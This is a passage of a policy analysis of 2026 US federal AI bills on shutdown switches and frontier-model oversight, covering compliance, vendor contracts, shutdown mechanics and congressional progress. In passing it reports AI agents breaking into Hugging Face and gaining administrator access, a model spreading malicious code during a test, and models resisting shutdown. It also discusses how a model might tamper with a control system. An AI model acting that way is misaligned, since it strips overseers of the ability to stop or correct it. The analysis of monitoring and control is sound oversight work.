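A developer first has to work out which bill covers it, and some summaries could be misleading. Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, an article for the legal website FindLaw, describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a bill that would apply to firms with "frontier models". That is the FRONTIER Act's term, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses its own size tests. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a September 8 briefing on AI law, leaves out those tests, so a small company that runs its own model could wrongly conclude that it is covered. To check whether a bill applies, a developer needs figures that ordinary accounts may not show, such as the number of computing operations used in each training run and the revenue from each model.

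Faegre Drinker's briefing wrongly ties the 15-day report to the use of a shutdown capability, a mistake that could cost a developer more. A developer that relied on the briefing might fix a covered incident without suspending anyone and file no report. At $2 million a day, it could owe $120 million sixty days after the deadline.

Steptoe's tracker lists a third bill, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which would give developers seven days to report certain activity to the Commerce Department. If Congress passed all three bills, a developer could have to report the same event under deadlines of 72 hours, seven days and 15 days. A single process built for the 72-hour deadline could meet all three. Developers covered by New York's or Illinois's law will need that process anyway, because starting January 1, 2027, both states will require reports within 72 hours.

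Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith gave the fullest advice on shutdown procedures in a TechTarget interview for chief information officers, published after July 23. She thinks most of the burden would fall on model developers, because the ability to intervene has to exist in the model before other companies can build on it. She expects providing that ability to be costly, partly because existing systems may lack it. She advises companies that want such controls to decide in advance how, when and at what level to use them, so that stopping one problem doesn't disable the whole system.

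Bhargava also said that the bill leaves the decision to use these controls to the government, which is only partly right. The text Lieu introduced in the U.S. House also requires companies to be able to suspend accounts they themselves have identified as risky, and it doesn't stop a company from shutting down its own system. A developer's procedure should therefore name the people who can order a shutdown without waiting for the government.

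Developers can start from advice on state law when preparing for audits and keeping records. *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, published on the legal website JD Supra, recommends a working group of lawyers, AI researchers and security staff. The group would compare the company's model development with the law's requirements and keep dated versions of the safety framework. Those versions would also help under the FRONTIER Act, since an auditor has to know which promises were in force when the company acted.

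California requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from public documents, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives goes further for audits, requiring a large developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years. Read literally, this would mean that a company that always offers a frontier model must keep every audit report indefinitely.

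The AI Kill Switch Act sets no general retention period, but a company under a shutdown order must preserve its logs. If the company normally deletes logs after 30 days and the order comes 40 days after the incident, it will already have deleted the logs from the incident.

The FRONTIER Act would limit state rules on outside audits and incident reports as well as on transparency about catastrophic risk. Steptoe's tracker describes only the limits on transparency, so a developer relying on it would expect more state duties to remain than the bill's sponsors intended.

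### Advice for businesses that buy AI

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models prompted the most specific advice on contracts, some of it before either bill reached Congress. Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem* is a July broadcast for businesses that depend on AI, based on the analysis of Sergei Tokmakov, a California lawyer. Tokmakov argues that most technology contracts cover a supplier's negligence and natural disasters, but not a government order against the supplier. After such an order, the customer would point to the promised uptime, and the supplier would answer that a legally required suspension isn't an outage.

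Standard terms usually favor the supplier. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson wrote NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* for British businesses in July. The article quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend a service if the law prohibits it. The terms also exclude all liability for the customer's losses. The article advises customers to negotiate remedies for a suspension, but warns that this will be difficult for cheap or off-the-shelf services.

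Tokmakov would define the service by what it does, such as summarizing documents, because a supplier that promised only a particular model may owe nothing once that model is unavailable. The supplier would have the right, and in larger deals the duty, to substitute a comparable model that meets a minimum standard of quality, after notifying the customer. Tokmakov says businesses that could switch models without renegotiating kept operating in June, but gives no examples. Customers could also export their prompts, fine-tuning data and logs during a suspension, and get help moving to another supplier.

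As a compromise on liability, Tokmakov proposes that the contract list government orders under force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. The customer couldn't claim damages for the suspension, but it would stop paying after a stated period. After a longer period, it could end the contract and get back any prepaid fees. If the customer sells its own AI features, its promises to its clients should have the same exceptions. Otherwise, it could owe them compensation that it can't recover from its supplier.

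A company also has to know where it uses AI. Bhargava says large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on AI functions in software they already use. The NEPIC article recommends asking suppliers which models they rely on and what they would do if one became unavailable. The notice in Tokmakov's substitution clause should come before the change whenever possible, because otherwise a bank that tested an assistant on one model might later find that the supplier had replaced it.

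*The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* prioritizes engineering changes. Gartner, a research and consulting company, wrote it after July 23 for the people who plan large companies' computer systems. Software that sends requests straight to one developer's model stops working when that model goes offline. Gartner recommends sending requests through a layer of the company's own software, which can redirect them to another developer's model or to an open-source model on the company's own servers. The NEPIC article points out that a supplier can still shut down a model that runs in a British data center, so having a supplier host its model nearby is not enough.

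The advisers disagree somewhat about older models. The NEPIC article suggests using them where they are good enough, because governments are more likely to shut down the newest and most powerful ones. Tokmakov worries that a supplier will quietly replace a frontier model with one two generations older. A customer can act on both points by choosing an older model itself and testing it.

### How advisers rated the risk

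Gartner considers disruption of outside models highly probable, though its free summary gives no figure. Bhargava was more cautious about the AI Kill Switch Act's chances, noting that legislators propose thousands of AI bills each year and most fail. She expected friction with the White House's priorities but hesitated to call the likely opposition significant, since both parties share the concern. Brooks Pierce saw momentum toward federal regulation in June. Mintz reported in August that many people expected the draft to die in committee, and it told businesses to keep preparing for several state laws.

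These views are compatible, because a model can go offline without a new law. The June shutdown happened under existing export law, so Gartner's warning could be right even if the bills are unlikely to pass. But one government-ordered shutdown is weak evidence that another is highly probable. Gartner also describes the proposed switch as a way to shut down tools that lawmakers "believe threaten the public", although the bill allows a shutdown only after a covered incident.

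Bhargava finds the AI Kill Switch Act broader than the state laws but expects it to cover few companies. Faegre Drinker gives the maximum penalties under that bill. Steptoe gives the maximum civil penalties under the FRONTIER Act and notes that the bill would make willful violations a crime. Neither firm estimates how likely a company is to be penalized. The bills may affect buyers mainly through their suppliers. Gartner says a supplier trying to avoid penalties might remove a model's features or limit how much customers can use it.

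Gartner and Bhargava also differ on liability. Gartner warns that a company relying only on its supplier's safeguards takes on "massive operational and contractual liability". Bhargava says responsibility depends on what caused the harm, which may involve the model, the customer's data and how each company managed the system. Her account is more convincing, because lacking a backup doesn't by itself make a company liable to its clients, though promising them uninterrupted service might. Bhargava also warns that some states won't let a company defend itself by blaming the AI.

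Advisers sell help with preparation, so they have a commercial reason to recommend starting early. Brooks Pierce ends its alert by inviting readers to contact its lawyers, and Gartner reserves its action steps for clients. Bhargava's view that ordinary users of AI probably fall outside the bill is more credible because it gives those users less reason to hire a lawyer.

### A bank with a hosted assistant

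Suppose Elm, an invented bank, runs customer service on a model hosted by Alder, the invented developer that both bills cover. Customers contact Elm 40,000 times a day. The AI assistant handles 30,000 of these contacts, and 250 employees handle the rest, 40 each. With overtime, the employees can handle 12,000. Elm pays $3 million a year for the assistant.

Elm would probably have no duties under either bill. It doesn't sell the model's services, so it is unlikely to earn $500 million from them, and it hasn't trained a frontier model. But if the government took Alder's model offline for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June, 28,000 contacts a day would go unanswered, or 532,000 in all. To handle them, Elm would need 700 temporary workers at $250 a day each, for a total of $3.3 million.

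Even with better contract terms, Elm would recover little of that. If Alder used terms like Anthropic's, Elm could claim nothing. Under Tokmakov's compromise, fees would stop after five days, saving Elm 14 days of fees, or about $115,000. A right to leave on day ten would restore service only if Elm had another supplier ready. Gartner is therefore right to emphasize a working backup.

If a backup model could handle 24,000 of the assistant's 30,000 daily contacts, and employees took another 2,000, only 4,000 a day would go unanswered. Protecting customers with the most urgent problems would cost Elm even less. If a tenth of all contacts, or 4,000 a day, concern stolen cards, fraud or blocked payments, employees could handle them all without any model. Elm needs a plan that sends those customers to a person first, and should test it before an emergency.

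One of Alder's older models might be enough as a backup, since Anthropic's other models stayed online in June. A different developer's model would protect Elm better if an order covered several of Alder's models. But a product from another software company might run on a modified version of Alder's model, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover that version too.

Other banks might turn to the same backup on the same evening, so Elm may need to reserve capacity with its supplier. Faegre Drinker reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned in August that cyberattacks could spread through technology providers that many institutions share. A shutdown order could cause a similar problem.

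Elm should also plan for more than 19 days, because an order under either bill could last for months. Only the AI Kill Switch Act requires the developer to notify users, so Elm's contract should require Alder to tell Elm promptly about any order. Once Elm knows about an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, it must not help Alder keep the model running, or it could itself face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

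Most of the advised steps would help Elm even if neither bill passed.

| Step | Value if neither bill passes |
|---|---|
| List the products that use AI and the models behind them | Useful, because suppliers add and replace models anyway |
| Keep a tested backup from another developer | Useful in a technical failure or under another export order |
| Negotiate terms on legal suspension, notice and exit | Useful, because existing law already allowed one shutdown |
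| Be able to turn the assistant off | Useful if it gives customers wrong answers |
| Check whether insurance covers a suspension | Useful, because some policies cover system failures without a cyberattack |
| Check whether fine-tuning makes Elm a frontier developer | Useful, because Illinois also counts fine-tuning |
| Write the bills' definitions and deadlines into contracts | Little or none |

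## Whether a company can shut a model down on command

Both bills assume that a company can stop its model when the government orders it to. The company's ability to do so depends mostly on whose machines the model runs on.

### Four places a model can run

A developer has the most control over its own servers. Every answer from a model starts as a request to an inference engine, the software that runs the weights on a set of chips. The developer can make that software refuse requests from one customer or from everybody. If the software fails, the developer can turn off the machines.

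Stopping inference doesn't undo what an AI agent has already done. An agent repeatedly gets a command from the model and runs it. Cutting off the model prevents the next command, but a program that the agent started on another computer keeps running. For example, shutting down Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious code that it had spread through a public registry during a test.

Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies. A cloud company can completely stop a model in its own data centers, but the developer can do so only if its contract or software lets it. This matters most under the AI Kill Switch Act, because Homeland Security's order goes to one covered company. If the developer received the order and couldn't switch off the cloud copy, the department would need a second order against the cloud company, and could issue one only if that company also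 met the bill's size tests. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem, because its emergency orders also bind cloud hosts that know about the orders.

Some customers run a model on their own hardware because they can't send their data outside. Such a customer can turn the model off at once, but the developer can stop it only by building in a permission that expires and then not renewing it. If the software had to fetch a new permission every day, a shutdown would take up to 24 hours. An installation with no internet connection might have its permission renewed by hand every three months, so it could run for up to three months after a shutdown order. A customer who managed to copy the weights out could run them without needing a permission.

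Nobody can stop every copy of a model whose weights are public, even if the developer and other download sites delete the file. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order could cover a stranger's retrained copy but not bind the copy's owner. An order can work fully only if it is issued before the weights are published, and only the Commerce Department could issue one then without waiting for an incident.

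| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How completely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Completely, apart from what agents have already done |
| Partner's cloud | Cloud company, and the developer if it has the means | Completely in that cloud |
| Customer's own hardware | Customer, and the developer if permissions expire | Completely for the customer; with a delay for the developer |
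| Published weights | Each holder of a copy | One copy at a time |

Read literally, the AI Kill Switch Act would prevent a large company that sells access to a model from also publishing its weights. The text that Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires a covered company to be able to "stop inference" of its technology and does not limit this to the copies the company runs. A company that published its weights could not comply, because it could not stop the copies other people run. The sponsors probably didn't intend a ban. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consider how companies make weights available when updating the bill's definitions, and could use that power to exempt published models. Congress could more simply limit the duty to copies under the company's control, as the final text of California's SB 1047 did.

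### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks the jobs its models perform in research, such as practice tasks during training, tests and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how the shutdown works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious enough problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests an answer, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The halt is delayed because the engine stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the halt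 immediate.

An agent that writes 50 words a second could produce 1,750 words in 35 seconds. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face could together have produced about 1.2 million, enough to issue many more commands. But a faster halt would have made almost no difference in the July attack, because OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

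Detecting a problem and deciding to act can still take much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up worrying activity, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. A halt could therefore come an hour after the first sign of trouble, with the halt itself taking the last 35 seconds, about 1 percent of the wait. Control Room can shorten this delay because the monitoring system can now pause some jobs without waiting for staff.

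The monitors can also miss things. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used for the inference it covered. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a switch but no monitoring, so a company could comply without using that extra computing power.

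The 35-second figure applies only to research, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. During research, training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

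OpenAI says its public services have a more centralized design and existing procedures for taking models offline and handling emergencies, according to 凤凰网. The research figure doesn't measure how quickly those procedures would work. A research job is also easier to stop, because only OpenAI's own staff are waiting for its results.

OpenAI also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after it began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

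The best evidence on public products still comes from June, when Anthropic could shut down two models within hours but couldn't cut off only their foreign users. Suspending particular users, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, can therefore be harder than shutting down a model for everyone.

In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, The Next Web reports. That argument didn't address how fast it could stop a model. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to shut them down, but the framework is a plan for dealing with that risk and doesn't show that the company can shut a model down on command.

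### Stopping a service that hospitals depend on

A shutdown can do harm even when the model does nothing critical. Suppose an emergency department treats 240 patients a day, and a model makes no medical decisions but drafts the notes for each patient, saving a doctor ten minutes. Losing the model would add 40 hours of work that day, or five eight-hour shifts, and patients would wait longer.

A power utility faces another danger if an agent is shut down partway through a job. The agent might have taken a line out of service for maintenance but not finished rerouting the power, and stopping it then could be worse than letting it finish. A well-designed shutdown would bring the job to a safe stopping point or hand it to a person, which takes longer than refusing the next request.

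The AI Kill Switch Act's milder measures could prevent some of this harm. Suppose hospitals and utilities make 5 percent of the requests to a service, and the company has to cut its total output to 20 percent of normal. An equal cut would leave them with a fifth of what they need. The company could instead serve them in full and cut everyone else to about 16 percent of normal. But it would have to know which requests come from hospitals and utilities, and many hospitals reach a model through another company's software.

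Exempting hospitals makes sense when the danger comes from certain users, such as criminals writing malware. If the fault is in the model itself, an exemption leaves the suspect model running where its mistakes could do the most damage. Moving the hospitals to an earlier version would be safer, if the company has kept one ready and the hospitals have tested it.

The bill doesn't ensure that officials would consider any of this in an emergency. The secretary must weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capabilities, but the clause on orders doesn't repeat that requirement. An order must be proportionate to the seriousness of the incident, but that test doesn't cover the harm the shutdown would do. An official would presumably think about hospitals anyway, but Congress could make sure of it by adding the infrastructure requirement to the clause on orders.

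The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require Commerce to weigh that harm either, though an emergency order can exempt particular users and must set a timeline for compliance. Commerce could use the timeline to give hospitals a few days to switch. A court might find an order arbitrary if it ignored hospitals entirely, but the court would normally rule too late to prevent the first weeks of harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act's notices to users might come too late to help them prepare. A company has to send them only after it receives an order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown after the service had stopped. A hospital that bought its software from another company would also depend on that company to pass the notice on.

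The switch itself could cause an outage. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, OpenAI's research models stop answering until the system is working again. This design is sensible for research, but in a public service, a control system that worked 99.9 percent of the time would cause almost nine hours of outages a year. If the models instead kept answering when the control system was down, an attacker could disable the switch by breaking that system. Neither bill specifies which design to use. Homeland Security's voluntary standards could reasonably allow one design for research and another for services that hospitals use.

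### Checking that the switch works

A company can install a shutdown system, write a procedure for it and believe that it works, then find in an emergency that one data center never received the command. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require Homeland Security to check until a company confirms that it has carried out an order. The department could investigate earlier, but if it doesn't, the first full test of a switch could be a real emergency.

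Regular drills would help, but passing them would be limited evidence that a switch is reliable. A switch that failed one time in 20 would have about a 7 percent chance of passing 52 weekly drills in a row. Companies would also be reluctant to cut off a whole public service for practice, and a drill on 1 percent of the servers could miss a fault that appears only when all the servers stop at once.

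Drills with a cooperative model also don't test the hardest case, a model that resists shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that some models had done this in its tests. OpenAI's design partly deals with the problem because the inference engine refuses the request, so the halt doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to an internal server in July, and a model with that ability might attack the control system. The refusal to answer after tampering protects against this only if the system detects the tampering.

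Other dangerous industries use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that it should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. Neither bill expressly requires a safety case for a shutdown switch. Such a case would need a list of every place the model runs, the results of timed drills, including some with parts of the control system deliberately broken, and evidence that someone would notice trouble in time to use the switch.

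| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a switch | Yes | Not expressly |
| Routine outside checks | None required | Yearly audit for large developers; assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
| What those checks cover | Not applicable | Whether the company follows its framework, and whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Check after an order | Required | Not required |

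The FRONTIER Act would require more checks, but they might never cover a company's ability to shut a model down. A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents. If it promised there to stop any model within 35 seconds, the yearly auditor would have to check whether it had substantially kept that promise. The auditor would have no such promise to check if the framework didn't mention stopping a model.

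An independent verification organization (IVO) could still object that a very large developer needed a working switch, and could ask to watch a drill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says assessors have access "at any time", but the bill gives them "timely access upon request", which may not allow a surprise test. The Under Secretary for AI Security could make the switch part of the yearly audits without a new law by requiring every framework to include a shutdown procedure and recent drill results.

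## The bills in Congress from August to December 2026

In late November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act.

The AI Kill Switch Act went to the House Homeland Security Committee and was still there on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. A bill can have a hearing and still remain in committee. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Each considers the parts of the bill within its jurisdiction, and the second committee gives opponents another place to delay it. On September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce, with three sponsors from each party.

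### August: a deadline and a proposed amendment

Lieu told CNBC in an August 6 interview, "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He said the bill as written would not affect models with published weights, though they might later become "part of the alert system". That supports the view that the sponsors didn't intend to ban large companies from publishing weights, although the text still has no exception for published copies.

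Lieu also compared the bill to crash testing for cars and said it would not slow companies down in building their models. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, so the comparison fits the FRONTIER Act's assessments better. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to stop a system but doesn't require any tests of how the system behaves.

The White House was pursuing a voluntary approach. In an executive order on June 2, President Trump had asked companies to have their models tested for hacking abilities, with access to the models up to 30 days before wider release. Officials met AI companies on August 4 to discuss how this would work. Companies can decline to take part, and a check before release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was using its prototype in July.

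Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a markup in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted to respond to the Hugging Face break-in by adding language on containment, which means keeping a model inside a closed environment while its developer trains or tests it.

A containment duty would apply earlier in such an incident than the rest of the bill. Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in after it happened. When the company's staff found that agents had compromised an internal server, a containment rule could have required it to show that its test environment was closed before it resumed testing in early July. The rule's effect would depend on where Congress put it. As a minimum requirement for frontier AI frameworks, it would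 bind only the two upper tiers.

The bill also gained the support of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had criticized the June draft. Trahan said in a release that Capitol Releases reproduced that the sponsors had worked with the group to address its concerns. She called its support critical to broadening the coalition behind the bill.

### September and October: letters to the House and the White House

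When the House returned from its recess, the two chambers had dozens of AI bills before them, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but warned that the process might not be quick.

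Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Saxena also mentions a measure that matches the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan still listed that bill as pending in committee on September 9, so it was probably not one of the eleven.

On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter asking House leaders to act on AI immediately. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists ten signers, seven Democrats and three Republicans. They include Lieu and Obernolte but not Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

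The signers asked Congress to "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, and to others that were ready for committees to consider. The two July bills were in the second group, so they still needed the committee approval that many of the bills competing for the same floor time already had. The letter showed that the sponsors of both bills wanted action, but the passages that Trahan's office published do not prioritize either bill.

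Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, instead urged the Trump administration to adopt federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for the ability to escape a test environment. The administration could expand its own testing without Congress, but requiring every developer to submit its models would probably take a statute, which the House sponsors were trying to pass.

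### Amodei's outline and Sacks's reply

The heads of the AI companies also asked for government action. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for the leading labs. The FRONTIER Act has more in common with this outline than the AI Kill Switch Act does.

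| Amodei's element | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | No | Yes, for large and very large developers |
| Outside testing | No | Partly: licensed assessors judge very large developers' safeguards |
| Evaluators inside the labs | No | Partly: assessors get access on request |
| Government power to block risky training | Not expressly | Yes, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
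| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one | No | No |

The bill's assessors could run tests as part of their reviews, but the July text doesn't require an outsider to test each new model before the company uses it. An assessor who visits on request also sees less than an evaluator who works at the company. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alarm about the agents inside Hugging Face. An evaluator working at OpenAI might have noticed them sooner, but only with access to the right logs.

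The waiting period is the largest addition. After finishing a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait before using it to help build a successor. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems the model could pass on to its successor, for example by writing flawed training code. Congress would have to define "much stronger" so that developers couldn't avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements.

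Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could impose a similar delay by suspending a model's internal use, but only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's proposal would make the lab wait even if nobody had found a danger, while the July text would let it start at once. The government might first learn about the model from a quarterly summary that arrived after the model had been working on its successor for weeks.

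David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable when the largest companies ask for regulation, and Anthropic would benefit from any rule that slowed its competitors more than itself. But the waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

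Sacks's objection also has limited force against the FRONTIER Act. Only very large developers, the top tier, would have to hire an independent verification organization. A startup that trained one frontier model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents. The greater risk of capture is in the assessments, because each developer would choose its own assessor.

Trump could veto either bill, and Sacks's reaction suggests that support from AI companies will not by itself win over the administration and might count against a bill. However, Sacks was not commenting on either bill, and the White House might treat an off switch differently from a law on training.

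### The election and Lieu's plan for the lame-duck session

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms. They plan to introduce AI bills after they take over in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The proposals would require independent testing of advanced systems and strengthen consumer protection. They might also clarify when an AI company is liable for harm.

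Lieu wants to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, when the old Congress meets after the election and can still pass laws until January 3. According to Broadband Breakfast, he told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that the bill was a common-sense idea and that "it can be done in a lame duck session". Republicans still control the House floor during those weeks, so he needs their leaders' help, and Moran, a Republican sponsor, can make the case to them.

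On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair without opposition. It is the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, and he will be the first Asian American to hold it. The chair runs meetings of the party's House members and takes part in leadership decisions but doesn't control the floor schedule. The position should help Lieu more once his party's leaders begin setting that schedule in January.

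Because of the election, Republicans who want to limit state AI laws will have less bargaining power in January, so they have a reason to settle on a version of the FRONTIER Act before then, while Democrats who want stronger rules have a reason to wait. The AI Kill Switch Act barely touches state law, so it gives the parties little to bargain over. Its chances in December depend more on whether Republican leaders want to give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power and whether they can find time for the bill.

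If they do, they would most likely attach it to a larger bill. A measure still in committee at the end of November has little time to pass both chambers on its own. Congress usually finishes its annual defense bill and some of its spending bills in December. The sponsors would have to persuade the negotiators on such a bill to accept 15 pages that create a new federal power and define loss of control in a way that covers harmless events.

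### Trahan's federal floor

On November 19, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The main change is to the limits on state laws. The July text would bar state rules on three subjects, even those stricter than the federal ones. The revision would preempt only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast.

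Trahan promised the full text of the revision in her announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, but only a summary was available by November 26. The summary has no legal effect, so the two committees still had the July version before them. If the new text arrives in time, a committee could substitute it for the old one at a markup without changing the bill's number.

The announcement calls the revision "her updated" act. Obernolte's position matters because he had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and accepting a floor would mean giving up much of what he wanted. Under the July text, a developer could follow one set of federal rules on disclosure, audits and incidents. With a floor, it would also have to follow any stricter state rules. A company that offers the same model everywhere would in practice follow the strictest state's rules.

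A floor would address Americans for Responsible Innovation's main objection, that the bill would permanently stop states from doing more. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. The answers below assume that the revision keeps the July text's other duties.

| State rule | July text | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Barred | Displaced by the 72-hour federal deadline |
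| New York's 72-hour incident reports | Barred | Probably displaced, because the federal list of incidents is broader |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Barred | Depends on how the law compares them with federal audits |
| A future rule requiring reports of the same incidents within 24 hours | Barred | Survives |

Illinois is the hardest case. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $900 million on AI development over the past 36 months. Illinois would require it to hire an auditor from 2028, because its revenue is above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would not, because it requires yearly audits only from the middle tier up, and that tier starts at $1 billion in spending. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they might find the federal one more protective and rule that it displaces the Illinois act, and the developer would no longer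 need an audit. If they compared the duties company by company, Illinois could still require the audit.

State laws can also be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only after a death. The federal deadline is 72 hours, but it also applies to a loss of control that hurts nobody. Congress could avoid having to decide which law is stricter by letting states enforce any rule that a company can follow while also obeying the federal one. The company would then report a death to the state within 24 hours and to Commerce within 72 hours.

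A federal floor doesn't automatically close the gap in timing either, because the revised bill could still override California's weaker reporting rule before Commerce had opened its own channel for reports.

### Lieu's planned testing bill

Trahan's change brings her close to Lieu's position. In December 2025, Lieu said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". On November 9, ten days before Trahan published her summary, he said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. He still appealed to the industry's dislike of varying rules, asking whether companies wanted the federal government or 50 states to regulate them.

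Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", with its own federal floor. The bill would overlap with the FRONTIER Act on audits and disclosure. It could add the most on testing, since the July text leaves much of that to the developers. A requirement for independent tests would also match the plans that Reuters attributed to Democrats.

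The planned bill could also supply the routine checks that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. If the planned bill's tests or audits included shutdown drills, the two bills would work better together than either would alone.

Lieu and Trahan would then each have a bill on audits and disclosure in a House that their party controls. They could merge the bills, and they would have a reason to include Obernolte, because the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto make Republican support valuable. Obernolte and Lieu led the House's bipartisan task force on AI together in the previous Congress, Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair.

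### January 3, 2027

Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they have become law. A bill that passes both chambers just before that date could still die, because the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If Congress is still in session when the ten days run out, the bill becomes law without a signature. If Congress has adjourned for good, the unsigned bill dies in a pocket veto, which Congress cannot override. To rule that out, Congress would have to send a bill to Trump by about December 22 and stay in session until the ten days run out.

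If the bills expire, their sponsors can introduce the same or revised texts in the new Congress. They would have to sign up their supporters again, and committees with Democratic chairs would start over. Trahan could introduce her revision with or without Obernolte, and Lieu could introduce his kill switch and testing bills separately or combine them.

New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the current Congress ends. A federal bill introduced in the next Congress would therefore have to deal with three state laws in force, whereas only California's was in force in July.
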